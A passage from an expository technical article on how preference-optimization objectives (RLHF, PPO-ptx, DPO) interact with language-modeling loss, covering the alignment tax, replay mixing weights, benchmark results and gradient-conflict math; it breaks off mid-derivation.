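# Gradient conflict between preference optimization and language modeling objectives

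## The two objectives and how they come to share one model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of ordinary text, and later adjust it to give answers that people like. The later training often weakens some of the skills the model gained from the text, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. One remedy is to continue training on text prediction during preference training, so that both objectives update the same parameters.

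### Predicting text

The language modeling loss is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the next token of ordinary text. For documents $d$ of $T$ tokens each, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{d \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{text}}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(d_t \mid d_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes all the network's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ the probabilities it produces, $d_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over documents from the collection $\mathcal{D}_{\text{text}}$. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same loss without dividing by $T$. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at a probability of 0.9, it would add 0.11.

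Training lowers a loss by following its gradient. The gradient $g = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter grows. Taken together the entries form a direction, the one in which the loss climbs most steeply, and a gradient step moves the parameters a short distance the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. A step computed from one loss can also change other losses, because the same parameters produce all of the model's outputs. For example, a step that improves answers about cooking also shifts, by some amount, the probabilities the model gives to a page of French or of Python code.

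Pretraining repeats this step over web-scale text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", which would be a good continuation of a quiz. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues next-token training on example responses to prompts. The loss has the same form as in pretraining, and only the data change.

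Preference optimization, training that makes the responses people prefer more likely, usually follows SFT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which set the pattern. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 prompts with ranked responses to learn what its labelers preferred, and 31,000 unlabeled prompts for the final reinforcement learning. Recipes have since grown much larger. Lambert describes an open one, Tülu 3, that uses roughly a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Several 2026 recipes end by distilling a number of specialist models into one. Preference optimization is now one stage among several, and the model has already learned more that this stage could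 undo.

### Raising a preference score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, then trained the reward model on every pair in the ranking with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

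where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r$ the reward, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead. The language model then generates responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and training maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{prompts}},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

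The second term is the KL penalty. It compares the probability of a response under the current model with its probability under a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model, and subtracts more as the two models diverge. Averaged over the current model's own responses, the log-ratio of these probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added it because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a language model optimized hard enough against it will produce poorly written responses that still score well.

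Their optimizer was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a general reinforcement learning algorithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later method, samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one against the others in the group. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) note in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* that this saves the memory PPO needs for a critic, a second network that estimates expected reward.

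*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The method, DPO, starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution, whose derivation *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal model is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward; $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put that into the reward-model loss, where only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt counts, and $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

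$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)\right], \qquad m_\theta = h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$$

Here $h_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio from the KL penalty: the log-probability of response $y$ under the current model minus its log-probability under the reference model. The margin $m_\theta$ therefore measures how much further the model has moved toward the preferred response than toward the rejected one. No KL term appears, but $\beta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ carry the constraint over implicitly. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair, which Kim and colleagues work out, is then

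$$-\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m_\theta)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

The DPO gradient has two terms. The first raises the likelihood of the preferred response, as ordinary next-token training would, and the second lowers the likelihood of the rejected response. DPO therefore already includes some language modeling, though on very different text from a pretraining corpus.

### Where the objectives part

A language modeling loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of its training text, including rare continuations, whereas the RLHF objective is highest when the model concentrates on responses that score well. Lambert explains this difference using KL divergence, which depends on the order of its two arguments. Next-token training on a fixed dataset minimizes the divergence from the data to the model. This divergence is averaged over the data, so it increases for every kind of text the model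 fails to cover. KL-penalized reinforcement learning minimizes the divergence from the model to the reward-scaled distribution $\pi^*$. This divergence is averaged over the model's own responses, so a response the model never produces adds almost nothing to it.

Suppose half the documents that contain a certain question continue with an answer and half with another question. The language modeling loss at that point is lowest, at 0.69, when the model gives each continuation a probability of one half. Now suppose the reward for answering is one unit higher, with $\beta = 0.5$ and that even split as the reference. The optimal RLHF model answers 88% of the time, which raises its language modeling loss on the same documents to 1.13, so no setting of the parameters achieves both optima.

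In real training, however, the two losses rarely apply to the same context. Preference data consist of prompts and responses, generally wrapped in special markers that separate the user's words from the model's, while pretraining text consists of web pages, books and code. A sufficiently flexible network could in principle behave one way inside the markers and another way outside them, so the two objectives are different but not incompatible. Whether they interfere depends on how much they rely on the same parameters, which has to be determined empirically.

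The InstructGPT results show that success at predicting text and success at satisfying human preferences are only loosely related. Labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also trained their supervised fine-tuning (SFT) models for 16 passes over the data. Measured by next-token loss on held-out demonstrations, the models began to overfit after the first pass, but further passes still improved both reward scores and human ratings.

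### Measuring the alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for what they saw during RLHF: compared with GPT-3, their models got worse at reading comprehension (the SQuAD and DROP benchmarks), at choosing sensible continuations (HellaSwag) and at translating French into English. The usual measure is a subtraction. In Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, the tax is

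$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

with $\Phi$ a score on some suite of general benchmarks. Kim and colleagues averaged five of them, covering general knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and math. DPO on a public dataset of harmlessness preferences took the average from 76.86 to 71.44 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 81.52 to 80.03 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The same data cost one model more than three times as much as the other.

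The damage also varies by task, which an average score doesn't show. When Sun and colleagues trained the same Llama model with DPO on 10,000 safety examples, its score for following precise instructions dropped from 67.28 to 41.22, its general-knowledge score fell by about five points, and its score on hard science questions rose slightly. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, found similarly uneven losses in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on preferences about financial filings: 0.55 points on extracting fields from a document, 3.52 on writing structured tool calls, and 30 on sorting queries into five categories.

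The measured loss also depends on which checkpoint serves as the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues used the pretrained model, which captures losses from all training since pretraining but is hard to compare with a chat model. Base models lack the question-and-answer format, so evaluators tend to score them by the probability they give to the right option, whereas they check a chat model's written answer. Lambert warns that scores can drop sharply when the test format does not match the way a model writes. Yuan measured from the SFT checkpoint, which isolates the preference stage, but still ran into a format mismatch. Partway through training, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under strict string matching and 98.8% when the scorer accepted "1" for "Item 1", so most of the apparent drop came from a change in style.

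The third option is an instruct model, a released chat model that has already been through SFT and usually preference optimization. Kim and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both started from instruct models, although Sun and colleagues' formula subtracts from the pretrained model's score. A drop measured from the instruct model's score reflects only the effect of the additional round of training, because skills the model lost in earlier rounds are missing from both scores.

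A tax figure means little without a preference score, since a model that skips preference training has no tax. Researchers therefore plot the two against each other and look for the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which neither objective can improve without the other getting worse. Kim and colleagues traced such a curve by training with five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5. A method that lowers the tax is an improvement only if it reaches a point beyond this curve, because changing $\beta$ is enough to move along it.

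### Adding the text back

Replay means training again on data from an earlier stage while learning something new. Applied here, it adds the language modeling loss to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the DPO loss or the negative of the RLHF objective, and $\gamma$ is the mixing weight. Ouyang and colleagues mixed the losses this way using PPO and a constant $\gamma$, and named the recipe PPO-ptx. Keeping the weight constant throughout training, called fixed weighting, is about the simplest option. More elaborate methods edit the gradients, vary the weights during training or search for the whole Pareto front, and most are based on the premise that the two losses conflict.

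Whether these methods justify their added complexity depends on two questions. The first is whether the gradients of the two losses oppose each other in language models, so that a small gradient step that lowers one loss raises the other (a gradient conflict). The second is whether any of these methods gives a lower tax than a carefully tuned fixed weight at the same preference score. The second question matters even if the gradients do conflict, because a well-chosen $\gamma$ already strikes a compromise between them.

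Much of the available evidence bears on these questions only indirectly, because many studies use other data in place of pretraining text. Yuan added a next-token loss, with a weight of 0.5, on the preferred responses in the preference data. Lambert calls the same kind of addition to DPO a regularizer. Sun and colleagues discuss PPO-ptx as an example of replay, but their own replay baseline mixes in 10,000 samples from UltraFeedback, a public set of instructions and responses. Kim and colleagues focus on SFT data because they claim that models solidify most of their general capabilities during SFT, which is hard to reconcile with how much a base model can already do.

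The substitution can change the answer to the first question, and the DPO gradient shows why. For a single pair, the inner product between that gradient and the gradient of a next-token loss on the preferred response is a positive multiple of

$$\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle$$

This expression is negative only if $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$ and points in a similar direction. Otherwise the two losses agree, more or less by construction. If the SFT term instead uses a web page whose log-probability has gradient $g_d$, the expression becomes $\langle g_d, g_w \rangle - \langle g_d, g_l \rangle$, which can take either sign. Agreement between DPO and an SFT term on its own preferred responses is therefore weak evidence about whether DPO agrees with pretraining text. The same caution applies to the second question, because a new method that beats a mix of 10,000 instruction samples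 might still lose to a tuned amount of pretraining text.

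## A fixed mixing weight in PPO-ptx and later replay

PPO-ptx is the baseline that more elaborate methods have to beat. Ouyang and colleagues described it in more detail than developers usually give for a training recipe, reporting the mixing weight, the amount of pretraining text used, and the effects of changing either.

### How the two gradients meet

PPO-ptx takes the RLHF objective $J(\theta)$, with the SFT model as the reference, adds a weighted log-probability of pretraining text, and maximizes the sum:

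$$J_{\text{ptx}}(\theta) = J(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{text}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(d)\right]$$

The added term averages over whole documents from the pretraining collection. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives plain PPO, which OpenAI trained as a comparison.

Ouyang and colleagues used replay before reinforcement learning began. They fine-tuned GPT-3 for two passes over the labelers' demonstrations, mixed with 10% pretraining data, and used the resulting model as both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the KL reference, with $\beta = 0.02$. They also tried 0% and 50% pretraining data, but 10% did slightly better in human ratings. The plain PPO models started from the same kind of checkpoint, so even the "no replay" baseline had some replay during fine-tuning.

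Reinforcement learning then ran for 256,000 episodes, an episode being one prompt, one response and its reward. Each round went like this:

1. The model responds to 512 prompts and the reward model scores the responses.
2. The code splits the 512 episodes into eight minibatches of 64.
3. For each minibatch it computes the PPO gradient and stores it in a buffer.
4. It then computes the gradient of the log-probability of randomly drawn pretraining documents, eight for every episode, multiplies it by $\gamma = 27.8$ and adds it to the same buffer.
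5. The optimizer, Adam, takes one step using the total.

Adam receives only the sum of the two gradients. If they point in opposite directions for a parameter, they partly cancel, and the direction of the update depends on $\gamma$. The procedure does not check for such conflicts or adjust to them.

Eight documents per episode comes to about two million documents over a run, or at most about four billion tokens if every document filled the model's 2,000-token context. Adding them doubled the training time. The 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx run still took far less computation than pretraining, at 60 petaflop/s-days compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

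The amount of pretraining text mattered separately from its weight. With $\gamma$ held constant and only four documents per episode, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training, even though its gradient was part of every step. Ouyang and colleagues attributed the effect of document count to noise, since a gradient estimated from more documents is more accurate. In preliminary runs with 32 documents per episode, human ratings improved but training took several times longer, so they chose eight as a compromise. Some of the apparent conflict between the two objectives may therefore come from a poorly estimated gradient, which more data would fix with no need to modify the gradient's direction.

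### Why 27.8 means little on its own

Neither loss has natural units, so a weight of 27.8 does not mean that the text counted nearly thirty times as much as the preferences.

The text term in the objective above contains $\log \pi_\theta(d)$, a sum over all the tokens in a document, whereas the language modeling loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ divides that sum by the number of tokens $T$. For a 2,048-token document, a weight of 27.8 on the average equals a weight of 0.0136 on the sum. Published formulas, including this one, tend to show the sum, while standard cross-entropy routines average by default. Two implementations that use the same coefficient, one following the formula and the other calling a library routine, can therefore weight the text term differently by a factor of about 2,000.

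The scale of the preference gradient is just as arbitrary. If a developer doubles every reward and also doubles $\beta$, the optimal RLHF model stays the same, but the preference gradient doubles, so the same $\gamma$ gives the language modeling gradient half as much relative weight. The scale also depends on the PPO implementation. Many implementations rescale the advantages (estimates of how much better a response did than expected, which multiply the gradient) to have a standard spread, and others don't.

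Shanghai AI Laboratory followed the InstructGPT method when training its open model InternLM2. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives a coefficient of 0.5 and about half as much pretraining data as PPO data. The coefficient is 56 times smaller than OpenAI's, applied to perhaps a sixteenth of the data. But the InternLM2 team skipped advantage rescaling and used a different reward model, so we can't tell from these figures which laboratory's pretraining text had more influence on training.

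Only the ratio between the two weighted gradients matters much, because Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient. Multiplying both losses by ten therefore changes almost nothing, but multiplying only one of them by ten changes a lot. This is why $\gamma$ needs a new sweep in every new codebase. A paper that outperforms a baseline with 27.8 copied into different software has not shown that it beats a tuned fixed weight.

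### What mixing recovered

The table below gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. Few-shot prompts contain some solved examples, and zero-shot prompts contain none. F1 measures overlap with a reference answer, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
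| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |

In the few-shot tests, mixing recovered all of the performance lost on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of that lost on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, the mixed model outperformed GPT-3. This is a strong result for a single constant used at every model size, and a competing method could improve on it by only a few points on these tasks.

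Zero-shot DROP is the exception. Plain PPO lost more than 14 points there, and mixing recovered two of them. An SFT model trained without reinforcement learning scored 15.79, so most of the drop probably comes from training on demonstrations, and no mixing weight in the later stage was likely to undo that. With a few solved examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx comes back to within two points of GPT-3. The model seems to have kept most of the skill but lost the habit of giving a bare short answer without examples, and a better way of combining gradients would not obviously fix that.

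Mixing also hurt performance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because many people answer them with a popular falsehood. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave a truthful and informative answer 19.3% of the time. PPO raised this to 52.4%, but PPO-ptx reached 28.5%, so mixing removed nearly three-quarters of the gain. The loss was smaller in larger models. The 6-billion model scored 57.4% with PPO and 46.4% with PPO-ptx, and the largest scored 75.2% and 68.9%.

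A plausible explanation is that web text repeats the misconceptions TruthfulQA tests for, so raising its likelihood makes the model more likely to give those answers again. A small model may also have less capacity to fit web text without repeating its misconceptions. The pattern is not consistent, however, because the largest model also fell from 58.8% to 31.5% under a prompt that combined the same format with an instruction to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. With the instruction alone, it rose from 38.2% to 49.4%.

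Labelers' preference for PPO-ptx responses was close to their preference for PPO responses, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Mixing in pretraining data thus greatly reduced the benchmark regressions with little change in labeler preference, which RLHF was meant to improve.

### Turning the weight, the KL penalty and the clock

Ouyang and colleagues varied $\gamma$ on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and measured performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, along with the validation reward, which is the reward model's score on held-out prompts. Both benchmarks recovered at $\gamma$ of 20 or more. The reward fell as $\gamma$ rose, and some tasks were more sensitive to $\gamma$ than others. The chosen value, 27.8, is a little above the recovery point and lowered the reward only slightly. It also worked acceptably for models of up to 175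 billion parameters.

They then tried to get the same protection from the KL penalty alone. They set $\gamma = 0$, used the original GPT-3 as the reference model, and raised $\beta$ as high as 2.0, a hundred times the default. Benchmark scores never fully recovered, and the reward fell steeply.

This failure makes sense because the penalty compares the two models on responses to customer prompts, more than 96% of which were in English. A model can stay close to GPT-3 on those and still drift on French sentences or encyclopedia passages, because parameters that the prompts barely constrain can change. Pretraining text constrains them directly. The same sweep shows that an alignment tax can persist even when the penalty keeps the model very close to GPT-3 on the training prompts, which is a reason to be careful with any method that measures forgetting only on those prompts.

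Third, Ouyang and colleagues varied the length of training. They trained the 1.3-billion model for 512,000 episodes, twice the standard length, with three random seeds and the pretraining mix at its usual weight. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started out above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. The weighted sum of the two losses has its own minimum, which the model had evidently not reached at 256,000 episodes, so the success of 27.8 depended partly on when training stopped. They saw no benefit from the longer runs and so lost nothing by stopping early, but anyone who compares a new method against a fixed weight should train both for the same number of preference steps, and preferably report results for more than one training length.

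Reward after a fixed number of episodes could fall as $\gamma$ rises, as it did in the first sweep, even if the two gradients don't oppose each other. Adam keeps the length of its steps roughly constant, so adding the text gradient leaves less of each step for preferences. Suppose the two weighted gradients are equally long and exactly perpendicular, so that a small step along one doesn't raise the other's loss. A step of fixed length along their sum makes only $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, of the progress on preferences that the same length of step along the preference gradient would make. If a larger $\gamma$ makes the text gradient three times as long as the preference gradient, the figure drops to 32%.

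Ouyang and colleagues never measured the angle between the two gradients, so their sweep can't distinguish dilution from conflict. Longer training would make up for dilution, at least until the two losses began to compete, but it wouldn't remove a true conflict.

Human ratings were insensitive to the exact value of $\gamma$, so some of the reward lost to mixing may not have reflected anything people valued. A term that limits how far the language model optimizes the reward model's score can lower that score without lowering quality.

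### The term in later recipes

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) restates the PPO-ptx objective, with the weight written as $\lambda_{\text{ptx}}$, as a way to keep the model from losing language skills and knowledge. Alibaba also used a pretraining gradient to train the chat versions of its Qwen models. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) says that too large a coefficient held back learning from the reward model, while too small a coefficient barely reduced the alignment tax.

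The Qwen team found that, with their reward model and a KL coefficient of 0.04, the KL penalty alone protected common sense and reading comprehension, so only code and math needed further help. OpenAI could not protect reading comprehension this way. OpenAI's sweep is the better evidence, because the Qwen team reported their result without scores and tied it to one specific reward model, but the disagreement suggests that the need for replay varies with the reward as well as the skill. Both teams found that the pretraining gradient works only with far more pretraining data than PPO data. InternLM2 used half as much pretraining data as PPO data, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

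When developers moved from PPO to DPO, the purpose of the added term changed. Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ plus a next-token loss on the preferred responses with a coefficient of 0.2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that this loss was added to keep the desired formatting and to stop the log-probability of preferred responses from falling, and does not list preserving general skills learned from web text as a reason.

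The second reason needs some explanation. DPO rewards only the margin between two responses. If training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 1 and that of the rejected one by 5, the margin grows by 4 and the DPO loss improves, even though the model has become less likely to produce the answer people wanted. A likelihood term penalizes that first drop. Write $\alpha$ for its coefficient, and $g_w$ and $g_l$ again for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step down the combined loss then raises the preferred response's log-probability as long as

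$$\big(\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta) + \alpha\big)\,\lVert g_w \rVert^2 \;>\; \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)\,\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$$

At the start of training, $m_\theta = 0$ and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO factor is 0.05. If the likelihood term sums over tokens, its weight $\alpha = 0.2$ is four times the DPO factor, and the preferred response can lose likelihood only if $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ is more than five times $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$. If the term averages over a 500-token response, the effective $\alpha$ is 0.0004 and the threshold drops from 5 to 1.008, which gives the preferred response almost no protection. This is the same normalization problem as in PPO-ptx, so it helps when developers state which convention they use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) states that its DPO loss sums log-probabilities over the whole response without dividing by length.

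Meta's Llama 3 developers also found a small conflict within DPO. Special formatting tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, so the loss pushes the probability of the same tokens up and down at once. The developers suspected that this destabilized training and removed those tokens from the loss, without needing gradient projection or reweighting.

Other developers have reused the likelihood term with different weights. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model for grading other models' answers, trained with DPO plus a likelihood term on the chosen responses. Its developers call the term's coefficient "RPO α". They tried only 0.5 and 1, and kept 1.

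The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recent descendant of PPO-ptx. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks and added a PTX loss, a name taken from InstructGPT. The developers computed this loss on hand-selected, high-quality samples instead of random pretraining documents. They wanted to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of tasks in the reinforcement learning. They credit the loss with substantially better generalization across domains, but they report no comparison run to support this.

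It is less clear whether the practice survived into 2026. The reinforcement learning objective in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) contains the reward and a penalty for moving away from the model that generated the responses, but no language modeling term. This omission is weak evidence on its own that the practice ended, because the formula displayed for Kimi K2 also leaves out the PTX loss, which is described only in the surrounding prose. Lambert takes a firmer view in *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his textbook, where he classes both pretraining gradients and the likelihood term in DPO as "scaffolding", additions that stabilize one setup and tend to disappear in the next generation of models.

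Developers are also dropping the KL penalty, at least in recipes for models that use tools. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. When his own team trained agents to operate a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team dropped it from the final recipe. He also says that answers a program can check are much harder to game than a reward model's score, which removes one of the old reasons for using the penalty.

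Open recipes have moved from raw pretraining text toward curated samples or no replay at all. This shift does not show that fixed replay failed. Laboratories drop components for many reasons, including cost and the addition of other stages that repair the damage, and they seldom publish the run that would show how much a component helped. Most detailed knowledge of a fixed weight on raw text in preference training still dates from 2022.

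### Replay that improves the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found cases where mixing generic text into fine-tuning made models better at the new task. In the earlier examples, replay seemed to protect the old objective by giving up some performance on the new one.

Their main experiments used models of 150 million parameters and a fixed budget of four billion training tokens. In the first stage, each model trained on C4, a large collection of web text. In the second, it trained on four million tokens from a target domain, either mathematics (FineMath), code (StarCoder) or instruction following (Flan). They varied the fraction of second-stage steps that used fresh C4 text, and shortened the first stage to keep the total length of every run the same. They tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the target data separately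 for the baseline without replay.

They scored each run by its loss on held-out target text, then converted that loss into data efficiency, which is how many times more target data the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss. The best replay fraction was above zero in all three domains. The main text gives gains of 1.87 times for instruction following, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code, although a figure caption gives 1.87 for mathematics. Code, which C4 filters out, tolerated the least replay.

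In a second set of experiments, both stages shared one continuous learning-rate schedule, which made the baseline much stronger. Replay still helped, by a factor of 1.53 to 2.06, but the gain depended on how new the target data were to the model. When the first stage included three-quarters of the target data, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt.

Kotha and Liang also tested replay on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. When a model learned web navigation from a limited set of human demonstrations, mixing in general instruction data raised accuracy by up to 4.5% from a baseline of 32.86%. This worked better than mixing in demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset. For Basque, replaying web text raised accuracy on a commonsense test by up to 2%. These runs did not hold total training constant, since a replay fraction of $\rho$ multiplies the number of steps by $1/(1-\rho)$,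 so the controlled experiments are cleaner evidence, even though their models are tiny.

They offer two hypotheses. One is that replay softens the jump in training loss during the first few steps of fine-tuning, or leaves more time to recover from it. The other is that replay reduces overfitting, which they illustrate with linear regression in 400 dimensions, where the "pretraining" and "fine-tuning" data follow slightly different coefficients. With fewer fine-tuning points than dimensions, the regression fits noise, and adding pretraining points improves it even though their coefficients are slightly wrong. Regularization that shrinks the coefficients worked even better in this toy problem, but in the language models its nearest equivalent, weight decay, made little difference and did worse than replay.

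Adding a moderate amount of generic text lowered the target loss, which suggests that the generic and target gradients did not oppose each other on held-out text. A training algorithm, however, only has the gradient on the training sample. After many passes over four million tokens, much of that gradient points toward memorizing the sample. A replay gradient can oppose it and still reduce the loss on new text. In that situation, the inner product of the two gradients would be negative when replay is most useful, and a method that edited the replay gradient to remove the conflict would lose the benefit.

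How far this carries over to preference training is uncertain, because both losses in these experiments are next-token losses on fixed text. In RLHF, the model generates new responses throughout training, so it can't memorize a fixed set of answers in the same way, though it can overfit to the flaws of a reward model. DPO uses fixed pairs, so it is closer to the fine-tuning case. A few InstructGPT results hint that replay made preference training more stable. For instance, plain PPO diverged at learning rates above $8.05 \times 10^{-6}$, and PPO with the pretraining mix was less sensitive to the learning rate. The nearest thing to a direct test is the sweep over $\gamma$, where human ratings stayed flat, showing neither the harm expected from a serious conflict nor the kind of gain that Kotha and Liang measured.

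## What conflicting gradients are and when they do harm

OpenAI's sweep over $\gamma$ did not show whether the two gradients opposed each other. Even a measured angle between them would need careful interpretation, because two gradients can conflict while both losses fall, and they normally point in exactly opposite directions at the best compromise a fixed weight can reach.

### One small step on the mixed loss

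Write $g_{\text{pref}}$ and $g_{\text{LM}}$ for the gradients of the preference loss and the language modeling loss. Training on the mixed loss moves the parameters by $-\eta\,(g_{\text{pref}} + \gamma\, g_{\text{LM}})$. If the step is small, each loss changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that movement, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results:

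$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} \approx -\eta\left(\lVert g_{\text{pref}}\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\langle g_{\text{pref}}, g_{\text{LM}}\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} \approx -\eta\left(\gamma\,\lVert g_{\text{LM}}\rVert^2 + \langle g_{\text{pref}}, g_{\text{LM}}\rangle\right)$$

The squared lengths are never negative, so each gradient lowers its own loss. The inner product appears in both lines, so if it is positive, each objective gains from the other's step, and if it is negative, each loses some of the progress it would have made alone. In *CORD*, a method for training language-model agents on both task rewards and a teacher's guidance, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a positive weight changes the size of this cross term but never its sign. Tuning $\gamma$ therefore can't remove a conflict at a given point, though it does determine which objective loses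 more progress.

Dividing the inner product of two gradients by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is −1 when they point in opposite directions, 0 when they are perpendicular, and 1 when they point in the same direction. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when this cosine is negative, and most later work uses the same definition.

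For example, a model with two parameters might have a preference gradient of $(1, 0)$ and a language modeling gradient of $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Both gradients have length 1, and the cosine between them is −0.6. The table shows how fast each loss falls per unit of learning rate. Each loss would fall at a rate of 1 if its objective had a weight of 1 and were trained alone.

| $\gamma$ | Fall in preference loss | Fall in language modeling loss |
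|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 1.4 |

At $\gamma = 1$ the gradients conflict, but both losses still fall, at a rate of 0.4 instead of 1. The preference loss rises when $\gamma$ is above $1/0.6$, or about 1.67, as it is at $\gamma = 2$, and the language modeling loss rises when $\gamma$ is below 0.6. For any conflicting pair with cosine $c$, the largest weight that lets both losses fall is $1/c^2$ times the smallest. That factor is 2.8 here and 100 at a cosine of −0.1, so a mild conflict leaves plenty of room for choosing $\gamma$.

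*PiKE* (2025), which presents a method for choosing data mixtures, uses a stricter definition. It counts a conflict only when one task's gradient opposes the total gradient, so the step may raise that task's loss. The pair above conflicts at $\gamma = 1$ under the usual definition but not under this one. Papers that use different definitions can therefore report very different rates of conflict for the same training run.

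Conflict also reduces progress more than dilution alone does. In a step of fixed length with $\gamma = 1$, progress on each objective in the pair above is 45% of what it would be if that objective were optimized alone, compared with 71% for perpendicular gradients.

### Opposite gradients at the optimum

At a minimum of the mixed loss, away from any boundary on the parameters, the total gradient is zero:

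$$g_{\text{pref}} + \gamma\, g_{\text{LM}} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g_{\text{pref}} = -\gamma\, g_{\text{LM}}$$

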